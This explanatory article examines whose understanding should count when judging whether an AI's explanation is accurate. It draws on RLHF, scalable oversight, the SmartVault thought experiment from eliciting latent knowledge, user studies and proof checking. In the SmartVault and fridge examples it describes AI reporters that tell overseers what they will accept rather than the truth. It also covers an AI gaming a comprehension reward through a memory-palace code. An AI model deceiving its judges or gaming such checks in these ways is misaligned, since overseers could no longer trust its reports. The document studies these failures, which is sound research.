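# Whose comprehension counts when judging whether an AI explanation is accurate

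## Why an AI's explanation needs a human judge

An AI explanation is a description, in words or another readable form, of an AI system's actions, knowledge or computations, or of why something in the world is so. A chatbot gives one when a user asks why a contract clause is risky, and a coding agent gives one when it summarises its changes to a program. Many methods of checking and training AI systems depend on a judge, someone who reads the explanation and decides whether it is accurate, meaning that it matches the facts it describes. Judges differ in what they know, can follow and will accept, so one judge can approve an explanation that another rejects.

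A computer can check some AI outputs without a human judge, such as the answer to a sum or a program that comes with a set of tests. Developers now train models on many such tasks, a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A computer cannot check most explanations this way. If an agent reports that it deleted a file because the file was a duplicate, a test can confirm that the file is gone and that a copy exists, but not that duplication was the reason. The reason lies inside the AI's own computation, and accuracy about that computation is called faithfulness. In such cases developers rely on a person's verdict, or on a model that has learned from people's verdicts.

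### Training from human feedback

The best-known use of human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to sample requests. The researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a rater will prefer:

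P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. In the final step, the language model answered new requests and the reward model scored the answers. A training algorithm then adjusted the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

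No person rates the answers in that final step. The raters' judgment reaches the AI only through the reward model, so training can reinforce whatever they tend to like, including a confident tone or a plausible mistake. The method does succeed at pleasing raters, who preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure a model's honesty, which would require comparing its output with its "belief" about the right answer. They had no way to determine that belief, so they instead measured whether the model's statements about the world were true.

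Human feedback is now one part of a longer training process, and AI models supply a growing share of the ratings. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Supervising a system stronger than its judge

Human feedback is only as good as the rater's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight research studies what to do when raters can no longer do this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The judge, a person or a weaker model, usually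 gets help, for instance from a second AI that argues against the first.

Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games in 2025, and success rates fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using this kind of oversight protocol in production. After release, one person usually looks at one model's answer and decides whether to accept it, which is the situation *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses.

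An AI can also produce more work than a human judge can check, even when each output is still simple enough to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it means nothing. A reviewer who no longer reads the code has to rely on what the AI reports about it, so it matters a good deal whether the report is accurate and whether the reviewer could tell.

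### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage they would rate best.

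Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on an empty pedestal. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the people approve. But the model could hardly have predicted what a doctored camera would show unless something in its computation tracked the tampering. This is what "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" means by saying that the model "knows" the diamond is gone. The paper considers adding more cameras but treats this as unsatisfactory, partly because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every camera, and partly because safety would then depend on people installing sensors faster than an AI could defeat them.

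Their alternative is to add a second component to the predictor, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

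Two quite different reporters would pass that training. The paper describes them by assuming that both the AI and the human picture the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at every point in space. The *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and answers with whichever of the human's categories fits its position. The *human simulator* ignores what the predictor has inferred about the room and answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone.

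| Case | Where the diamond is | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | In the vault | "Still there" | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| Theft in plain view | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft behind a doctored camera | Gone | "Still there" | "Gone" | "Still there" |

Training compares a reporter's answers with the human's labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with each mismatch. On the first two cases both reporters match every label and have the same loss, so the data do not favour the honest one, the direct translator. The reporters give different answers only on the third case, which is the one that matters and the one people cannot label correctly. If that case is included in the training data with its wrong label, the direct translator's correct answer increases its loss.

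Christiano and colleagues set such labelling mistakes aside for most of their argument because they think careful methods could make them rare enough. One such method is to penalise only answers that a human is confident are wrong. They reckon that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. They regard it as a deeper problem that the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

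The story is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence that what a model represents can differ from what it reports. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and others in which researchers predicted from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even where the model's text was misleading. These studies make it plausible that models contain information a direct translator could report, but they do not show which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce.

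### Which human?

The SmartVault story has only one human. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and "a human's model". Christiano and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume, for the sake of argument, that all humans use the same Bayes net. They add that where people understand different things, one can collect labels from many people, each labeling the cases they understand, and "the human" then stands for some informal combination of them all.

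The simplification is fair when the aim is to show that training can go wrong however good the human is, because that argument holds for any human. But anyone running an oversight scheme, a procedure by which people check or train an AI, needs somebody to decide who understands which case.

Suppose a hospital keeps vaccines in a fridge that an AI monitors. Overnight the temperature probe fails and keeps repeating its last reading, 4.0 °C, while the fridge slowly warms. In the morning the AI could report falsely that "The fridge stayed at 4 °C all night," or truthfully that "The probe output latched at its last valid sample; actual temperature unknown."

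An engineer rejects the false report because the trace is flat, whereas a working probe would show small rises and falls as the compressor switches on and off. A nurse accepts it because 4 °C is within the usual range for storing vaccines and nothing on the display looks wrong. A schoolchild accepts it because the display shows a 4. The engineer also accepts the true report. The nurse understands "temperature unknown" and sets the vaccines aside, but cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right, and the child cannot understand the report at all. A reporter that had learned to simulate the nurse would therefore give the false report, and one that had learned to simulate the engineer would give the true one, although both would be giving "an answer a human would accept".

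A nurse can also be a better judge than the engineer. If the faulty probe had replayed an old stretch of normal readings, with the usual rises and falls, the engineer would have noticed nothing wrong. But a nurse who had restocked the fridge at three in the morning with the door wide open would know that the reading should have jumped then.

Even for the direct translator, someone has to specify which person it translates for. Its task is to fill in a person's model of the world with the values that person ought to believe, and the three readers have different models. The engineer's model can represent "probe stuck at its last value", but the child's may only represent "cold" and "warm". In that case, an honest translation for the child has to either leave out the fault or teach the child something new.

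Developers of existing training schemes already choose which humans count when they hire raters. In a passage headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia who followed instructions the researchers wrote. They conclude that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, and they don't claim it was the right group. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and because of cost, a single contractor labelled most of the comparisons. The agreement rate doesn't estimate how often people would mislabel the SmartVault, because a preference between two answers is less definite than a fact about a diamond. But the disagreement does make "the human" look like a strong assumption. Lambert still lists who produces preference data, and how many people it takes to represent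 a population, among the field's open problems.

Training can also specify who the judge is. Harris and colleagues trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, using a flawed reward that often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each training example carried a label stating how suggestible its evaluator was. The trained model gave different verdicts on the same sums depending on which evaluator it was told to expect. When told that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting absent from training, it endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs showed no such benefit, and judging one-digit sums is very different from explaining an AI's conduct.

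### Why the authors keep to plain questions

Christiano and colleagues avoid many disagreements between judges by limiting their problem to what they call narrow elicitation. They ask only for answers to questions that already mean something to the human, in cases where anyone who understood what had happened would find the right answer unambiguous. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies if a thief has carried it off, but not clearly if someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years. They also don't require an answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" when an AI has assembled the object from scratch, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry.

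One reason to focus on clear-cut questions is that every training strategy the researchers examined already fails on them, so borderline cases would add debate but no new information. The researchers also think that clear-cut questions may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people alive and well and leave them room to think, people can work out the harder questions later. And if it is unclear whether the humans in a predicted future are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

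*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment in which hired raters picked the best of four samples. The researchers' own choices matched the raters' 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. The paper notes that such queries have no unambiguous right answer, and that even people who share an understanding of the task and try to be consistent will disagree.

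The restriction removes many disputes over vague words and matters of taste, but not the one about the fridge. Whether the temperature stayed at 4 °C is a plain question with one right answer, and the nurse and the engineer still answer it differently. The restriction also relies on questions that are "already meaningful to the human", and what is meaningful depends on the reader. In one border case, the authors imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses, overseen by people who blame bad air, or miasma. If ten guests catch flu at a party, and these people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the AI should tell them that miasma was present. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not. The authors consider the idea of miasma too vague to yield a clear failure and would not count the case against a proposal. But if one of the overseers were a virologist, she would mark the answer that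 suits the others as false.

In the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, its authors conceded that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" but said they were comfortable without one as long as the failures they were studying were clear-cut. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that human judgments always carry the details of how people model the world, so no choice of question can make an answer independent of the person judging it. He accepted picking out a set of judgments at which the human is basically competent and eliciting the knowledge relevant to those, but he worried about assuming the human is competent at everything until something goes wrong. The first approach is safer but takes more work, because a list of the judgments at which the nurse is competent would not work for the engineer.

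## Accurate, understood and accepted are three different things

The nurse who reads that the fridge "stayed at 4 °C all night" understands the report and accepts it, but the report is false. When she reads the true report about the probe, she can't tell whether it is right. If an oversight scheme records only her verdict, the record won't show whether she was misled or didn't understand, so it helps to have separate terms for accuracy, understanding and acceptance.

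Besides *accuracy* and *faithfulness* (accuracy about the AI's own computation), there are three more. *Tested comprehension* is what a reader can correctly answer, predict or do after reading, while *felt understanding* is the reader's own sense of having understood. *Acceptance* is a judge's verdict that the explanation is good enough. Accuracy and faithfulness depend on the explanation and the facts. Tested comprehension, felt understanding and acceptance also depend on who is reading. Any two of the five can come apart:

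| Pair | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, faithfulness | An AI reports that it flagged a contract clause because the clause sets no limit on damages. The clause sets no limit, but the AI flagged it for its unusual length. |
| Accuracy, tested comprehension | The report that the probe "latched at its last valid sample" is true, but a child who reads it cannot say whether the vaccines are safe. |
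| Accuracy, felt understanding | "Summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun" seems clear to many people and is false. |
| Accuracy, acceptance | The nurse accepts the false report about the fridge. |
| Faithfulness, tested comprehension | A full list of a model's weights and operations describes its computation exactly, and nobody could predict an answer from reading it. |
| Faithfulness, felt understanding | A user finds "I chose this hotel because it is quiet" perfectly clear. The AI ranked the hotels by price. |
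| Faithfulness, acceptance | A bank manager refuses to believe an AI's correct report that it turned down an applicant because of her postcode. |
| Tested comprehension, felt understanding | A student leaves a lecture sure that she followed it and fails the first exercise. |
| Tested comprehension, acceptance | A reviewer follows an explanation well enough to find the mistake in it, and rejects it. |
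| Felt understanding, acceptance | A patient finds the account of his scan baffling and accepts it because a consultant signed it. |

### "No statistically significant difference"

Suppose a doctor asks an AI to summarise a drug trial, and it writes: "There was no statistically significant difference in relapses between the drug and the placebo." In the trial, 30 of 100 patients on the placebo relapsed, against 22 of 100 on the drug, a gap of 8 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, roughly how far it would vary by chance from one such trial to the next, is

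√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 points. The gap is therefore 1.3 standard errors wide. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about 20% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only when that probability is below 5%, so the AI's sentence is accurate.

A statistician reads the sentence as a remark about the strength of the evidence. From the trial's figures she can work out a 95% confidence interval of 8 points plus or minus about 12. The results are compatible with a drug that prevents 20 relapses per hundred patients and with one that causes 4 more. She also knows that the same relapse rates in a trial ten times as large would have been highly significant. A reader who doesn't know the convention can easily conclude that the drug has no effect, which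 the trial did not show.

Both readers accept the summary and feel they have understood it. To tell them apart, someone has to ask a question such as "Does this trial rule out the possibility that the drug prevents ten relapses in every hundred patients?" The statistician answers no and the other reader answers yes. Neither can see how the AI produced the summary, so neither can tell whether it is also faithful. If the AI claims to have compared the relapse figures but copied a press release, it has misdescribed its own work, even though its sentence about the trial is true.

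### Is accuracy relative to the reader?

It is tempting to say that the summary is accurate for the statistician and inaccurate for the other reader. The argument goes like this:

1. The job of an explanation is to leave its reader with true beliefs about what it explains.
2. An explanation is accurate to the extent that it does this job.
3. Readers who know different things form different beliefs from the same words.
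4. So the same explanation can be accurate for one reader and misleading for another.

The usual reply is that the second premise is false. A railway timetable can be correct in every entry even if a traveller misreads the Sunday column and misses the train. Likewise, what the AI wrote about the trial is true for everyone, and only how people understand it varies.

The premise also implies that a false report can count as accurate. If someone distrusts an AI so much that he believes the opposite of whatever it tells him, he would learn from the false fridge report that the fridge had warmed up, so the report would be "accurate for him". An AI that aimed at this kind of accuracy would sometimes have to say false things on purpose. In his 2017 post *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether an AI should, given people's biases, present inaccurate information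 that leaves them with a more accurate impression. A notion of accuracy that allows this is of little use to an overseer trying to check an AI's reports.

But a statement can be literally true and still mislead. Armstrong imagines an AI that promises "If you implement this strategy, the incidence of cancer will go down", without mentioning that everyone will be dead. This would mislead almost anyone, because people reasonably assume that a speaker would mention such a thing. A sentence's meaning can also depend on whose vocabulary applies. If the AI drops the word "statistically" and writes "no significant difference", in everyday English it has claimed that the difference is too small to matter, though a fall from 30 relapses to 22 may matter a great deal to patients.

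The reply therefore works only after someone has settled what the words mean, which involves deciding whose usage counts. Calling the trial summary accurate but misleading is then clearer than calling it accurate for some people only, because the remedies differ. A false statement needs correcting, while a misleading one needs an extra sentence, such as "The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect."

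### What philosophers of science say about the reader

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about scientific explanation. Carl Hempel, in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim and in later work, treated an explanation as a kind of argument whose premises include at least one law of nature and some particular circumstances, and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. For example, a pipe burst overnight because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full, and the temperature fell to −10 °C. The premises have to be true and the conclusion has to follow from them, but neither requirement depends on whether a reader understands the explanation. Hempel acknowledged that people also talk of explaining something *to* someone, but he treated that as a separate, practical matter.

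Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that explanation depends on context. An explanation answers a why-question, and every why-question contains a contrast. "Why did the agent delete this file?" might mean "rather than some other file" or "rather than archiving it". "Because it was a duplicate" may answer the first question but not the second. Context also determines what sort of reason is relevant. An engineer may want the line of code responsible, while the file's owner wants to know the purpose. Two readers can therefore need different explanations, but the truth of an explanation, such as whether the file was a duplicate, doesn't depend on who is asking.

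Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), gave the reader's abilities a larger role. He argues that scientists need an intelligible theory to understand a phenomenon, and that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it. One sign of those skills is seeing roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. Someone used to picturing a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone without that skill may find the theory's equations unintelligible. De Regt still requires an explanation to fit the evidence, so an explanation can be intelligible to a skilled reader and still be wrong.

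*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether understanding has to be true. Non-factivists point out that science is full of idealisations, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, which help people understand real things without being strictly true. Factivists answer that the inaccurate part of a helpful idealisation is not what makes it helpful. If the non-factivists are right, a judge who fails every explanation that contains a falsehood will reject some of the ones that teach people most.

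### How to test comprehension

Chen and colleagues also discuss the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" This suggests testing a reader's understanding by asking something that the explanation did not answer outright.

Armstrong's 2017 post turns this into a way of rewarding an AI. The AI explains a subject to a person, who then answers one yes-or-no question drawn at random from a huge set. The AI earns its reward if the answer is right. It doesn't know which question will come up, and there are too many to memorise, so its best strategy should be to help the person really understand the subject. The set contains the negation of every question, so always answering "no" is right only half the time. Many of the questions would be too technical for a person to follow, so a second AI rephrases them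 without knowing the answers or having any contact with the person. To save effort, the exam takes place only occasionally and without warning.

A commenter on the post found a loophole. The explaining AI could have the person memorise a row of imaginary objects that encodes the answers, a technique known as a memory palace. The rephrasing AI could then turn a question about protein ratios into "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" The person would answer correctly without understanding anything. Someone replied that the trick could work but was brittle, because both AIs would need to know the exact sequence of objects. Another limit is that the answer key comes from the explaining AI's own estimate of the facts, so a person who passes has grasped what the AI believes, even if it is wrong.

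Chen and colleagues give a simpler example of good answers produced with little understanding. One system predicts how far an object falls by looking up past observations in a table, and gets 83% of the test questions right. Another uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding just means scoring well, the table system understands falling objects better. But if the score is only evidence of understanding, one can still hold that the formula system understands them better, because the formula captures how distance depends on time. The same doubt applies to a person who has crammed for an exam, and the obvious precaution is to ask about cases far from any the person has seen.

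Researchers who study explanations of AI systems often ask readers to predict what the system will do. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In one, Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people and tested whether they could predict how its decisions would change when an applicant's details changed. Showing people the algorithm's inner workings improved their answers but not their sense of having understood, possibly because there was so much to take in. A survey that only asked people whether they felt they understood would have missed the improvement.

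A more demanding test is whether people do a task better afterwards, on new cases and without the explanation in front of them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as a difference between two groups:

effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

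Ai and colleagues scored explanations by how much people learned from them, so one that people enjoyed but learned nothing from would score zero. They compared ways of teaching people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. Some participants learned on their own from examples, some read explanations written by AI models, and some read short explanations by an expert. All of them then worked on circuits and two related problems, one about water flow and one about searching a list. AI models acting as judges had rated the AI-written explanations above hand-crafted ones, but people who read the AI-written explanations did no better than people who had taught themselves. The expert's short explanations may have helped participants who were stronger to begin with. The analysis was exploratory, so it is better treated as a warning about relying on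 ratings than as a measurement of how well AI teaches.

### What readers infer from what an explanation leaves out

The lay reader's mistake about the drug trial concerned something the summary did not say. Xuan and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning, explanations of models that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any mistake had to come from how participants read the explanations.

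Each participant saw four explanations. A bar chart showed how much each measurement mattered to the model overall, and a plot showed how one person's prediction changed as two measurements varied. A counterfactual described the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the fourth explanation was the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree. Each explanation came with two statements to mark as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about something the explanation settled, and the other was about something it left open. For example, the bar chart shows that body mass index matters to the model, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk, so the right response to a statement about the direction was "cannot infer".

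On questions the explanations answered, 85% of participants were right about the plot, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. On questions the explanations left open, the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% for picking one of the three answers at random. Participants who did well on what the explanations stated were no better than others at noticing what the explanations left out.

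Participants rated the bar chart and the plot as easier to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that the most comprehensible explanations are also the most open to misreading. Their data support this in comparison with counterfactuals, but the difference from the bare model, which people found hard to understand, is not statistically significant. People who read too much into the bar chart or the bare model were also more confident than those who didn't. Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because it looked like giving up, which would make misreading seem more common than it is. Even so, many people who came away with a false belief would have passed a quiz limited to what the explanation states.

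### Measures that need no human reader

If human readers are this unreliable, one option is to check explanations against the AI directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by running experiments on a model and training a second copy to describe the results. In one kind of experiment, they give the model a question with a hint such as "Hint: B", remove the hint, and see whether the answer changes. The copy has to predict whether it would change and what the new answer would be. In another, they replace some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, with those from a different text, and the copy has to describe the effect on the output. The copy also has to describe what a feature, a particular pattern in the activations, responds to. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and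 "Paris", a good description is "city names".

The training worked to a useful degree. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features, its descriptions of new ones scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. A different model with the same training, Qwen3-8B, scored 70, and reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored 59. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well, so the advantage may only require similarity to the model being described.

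The hint experiment comes close to measuring faithfulness without a reader, since the answer either changes or it doesn't. For feature descriptions, the reader is another model, the simulator. The reference procedure picks whichever description best enables the simulator to predict where the feature will be active. Some of the trained models' descriptions did slightly better with the simulator than the references did, so matching the references is not quite the same as being accurate.

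A model also does the reading in natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and report the quality as

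fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two models could end up using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising them for drifting away. The descriptions still contain falsehoods. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. The wrong name presumably still helps the reconstructor, because it points to the right dynasty. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, notes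 that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, a critique of the method, cites a test in which a language model without access to the activation made up a description from the text alone, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from it about as well. A good score therefore doesn't show that a description came from the activation.

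It is also hard to tell when a description is unfaithful. Anyone can check whether the text mentions a king, but that doesn't settle whether the description is faithful, because a description is supposed to report what the model was representing, and the model may have misread the text. For that reason, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call a description false even when it mentions dogs and the text is a baking recipe. Dogs are unlikely to be part of the computation, but nobody can rule them out.

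Better evidence comes from changing a description and watching what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edited description back into activations and inserted them into the model. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. Descriptions also helped them find faulty training data that had made an early version of the model answer English questions in Russian. They advise reading descriptions for their themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring words, and trusting specific details less.

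### Proofs that almost nobody has followed

Mathematics has a stricter check. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected n². According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the result also comes as a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. The check does not depend on anyone following the argument. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself reported that it had independently rebuilt the Lean proof and passed it through two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

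People still have to read the statement that Lean checked to make sure it means what they think it means. Maier found the file that contains it short and readable. The file defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest achievable growth rate. He also found that the statement covers slightly less than the paper's theorem, which allows division and gives an exact constant. The gap makes little difference to the exponent, but only a reader who knew the subject would have noticed it. With Lean, the human judge no longer has to follow 111 pages, but still has to be competent to understand a page of definitions.

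The matrix proof was accepted well before it was understood. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that "we now, finally, know the right answer", in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). In the same post he said that he and his dinner guests were still trying to process a different AI proof. Nobody at OpenAI, which released the matrix proof, had spotted that one of the proof's intermediate steps answered another question, open since the 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to check that all the items in a list are different. Two outside mathematicians noticed it, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026).

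Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners had objected to this way of doing mathematics in September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They do not dispute that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until it could fit in a textbook. They fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will crowd out that work.

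Mathematicians are doing some of the work anyway. After OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, several found their own proofs of it, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explains it to other researchers. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues, in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The group would then understand the proof, although no single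 member could pass an exam on all of it.

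## How experts and lay readers judge the same explanation

Suppose a homeowner asks an AI why the boiler keeps cutting out, and the AI answers, "The system has lost pressure. Top it up to 3 bar and it will run normally." A lay judge, someone without training in the subject, would probably accept this because it gives a cause and a fix. An expert judge, such as a heating engineer, would reject it.

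The expert notices that the answer doesn't explain why the pressure dropped. A sealed heating circuit doesn't use up water, so it probably has a leak or a faulty expansion vessel, the small tank that makes room for the water as it heats and expands. She knows that "pressure" here means the pressure of the water in the pipes and radiators, while the homeowner may be thinking of the flow at the taps. She also catches an error about the correct pressure. Most home systems should be between 1 and 1.5 bar when cold, and the safety valve opens at 3 bar.

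Subject expertise is only one of the skills that can affect how someone judges an explanation. Someone who uses AI systems every day may know nothing about boilers but still look up the 3 bar figure, because they know that these systems sometimes make up exact-looking numbers. A good teacher may realise that the homeowner doesn't know how to top up a heating system. A person can have any of these skills without the others, but studies that recruit "experts" usually select only for subject knowledge.

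### Jargon and circular explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine online experiments with 6,698 people to find out how lay readers judge explanations they lack the knowledge to check. They wrote explanations of little-known phenomena, such as why scented candles cause bladder cancer, at three levels of completeness. The circular explanation only restated the link, as burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate and this leads to cancer. The minimal one mentioned a series of physical, chemical and biological changes. The complete one described how the candles release harmful chemicals, which attach to people's genetic material and damage it, so that cells multiply out of control.

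Each explanation had a plain version, a longer version with technical terms added, and a version in which technical terms replaced ordinary words. With jargon added, the circular candle explanation specified that the change was in "base excision repair" but didn't explain what that is or how it leads to cancer. In the first three experiments, about 2,200 people rated how satisfying and how comprehensible the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the change in rating compared with the plain version. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.

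| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, by a modest 0.68 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. A circular explanation with jargon still scored about a point lower than a complete one in plain words. Lay readers could therefore tell good explanations from bad ones to some extent, but jargon made the worst ones harder to recognise.

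Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that a technical term fills it. To test this, they asked another 1,014 people how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the author seem more expert, which might be another reason for the rise. But it did so for complete explanations as well as circular ones, while satisfaction rose only for the circular ones.

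Readers found circular explanations more satisfying even when the added terms were nonsense. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis", which raised satisfaction by roughly 0.4 points. In another, they put invented words such as "bensatonicity" into fake social media posts, which raised it by roughly 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for real terms in the experiment with 1,014 people.

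These analyses don't rule out that people first liked an explanation and then reported fewer gaps in it. The next two experiments address this by drawing readers' attention to the gaps. In one, people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question such as how the chemicals change cell replication, and rated it again. The complete explanation contained the answer, but the circular one did not. In the other, people read a circular explanation and then had to write their own. Both tasks roughly halved the advantage of jargon, from about 0.95 points to 0.55 with the follow-up question and from about 1.1 to 0.5 with writing an explanation.

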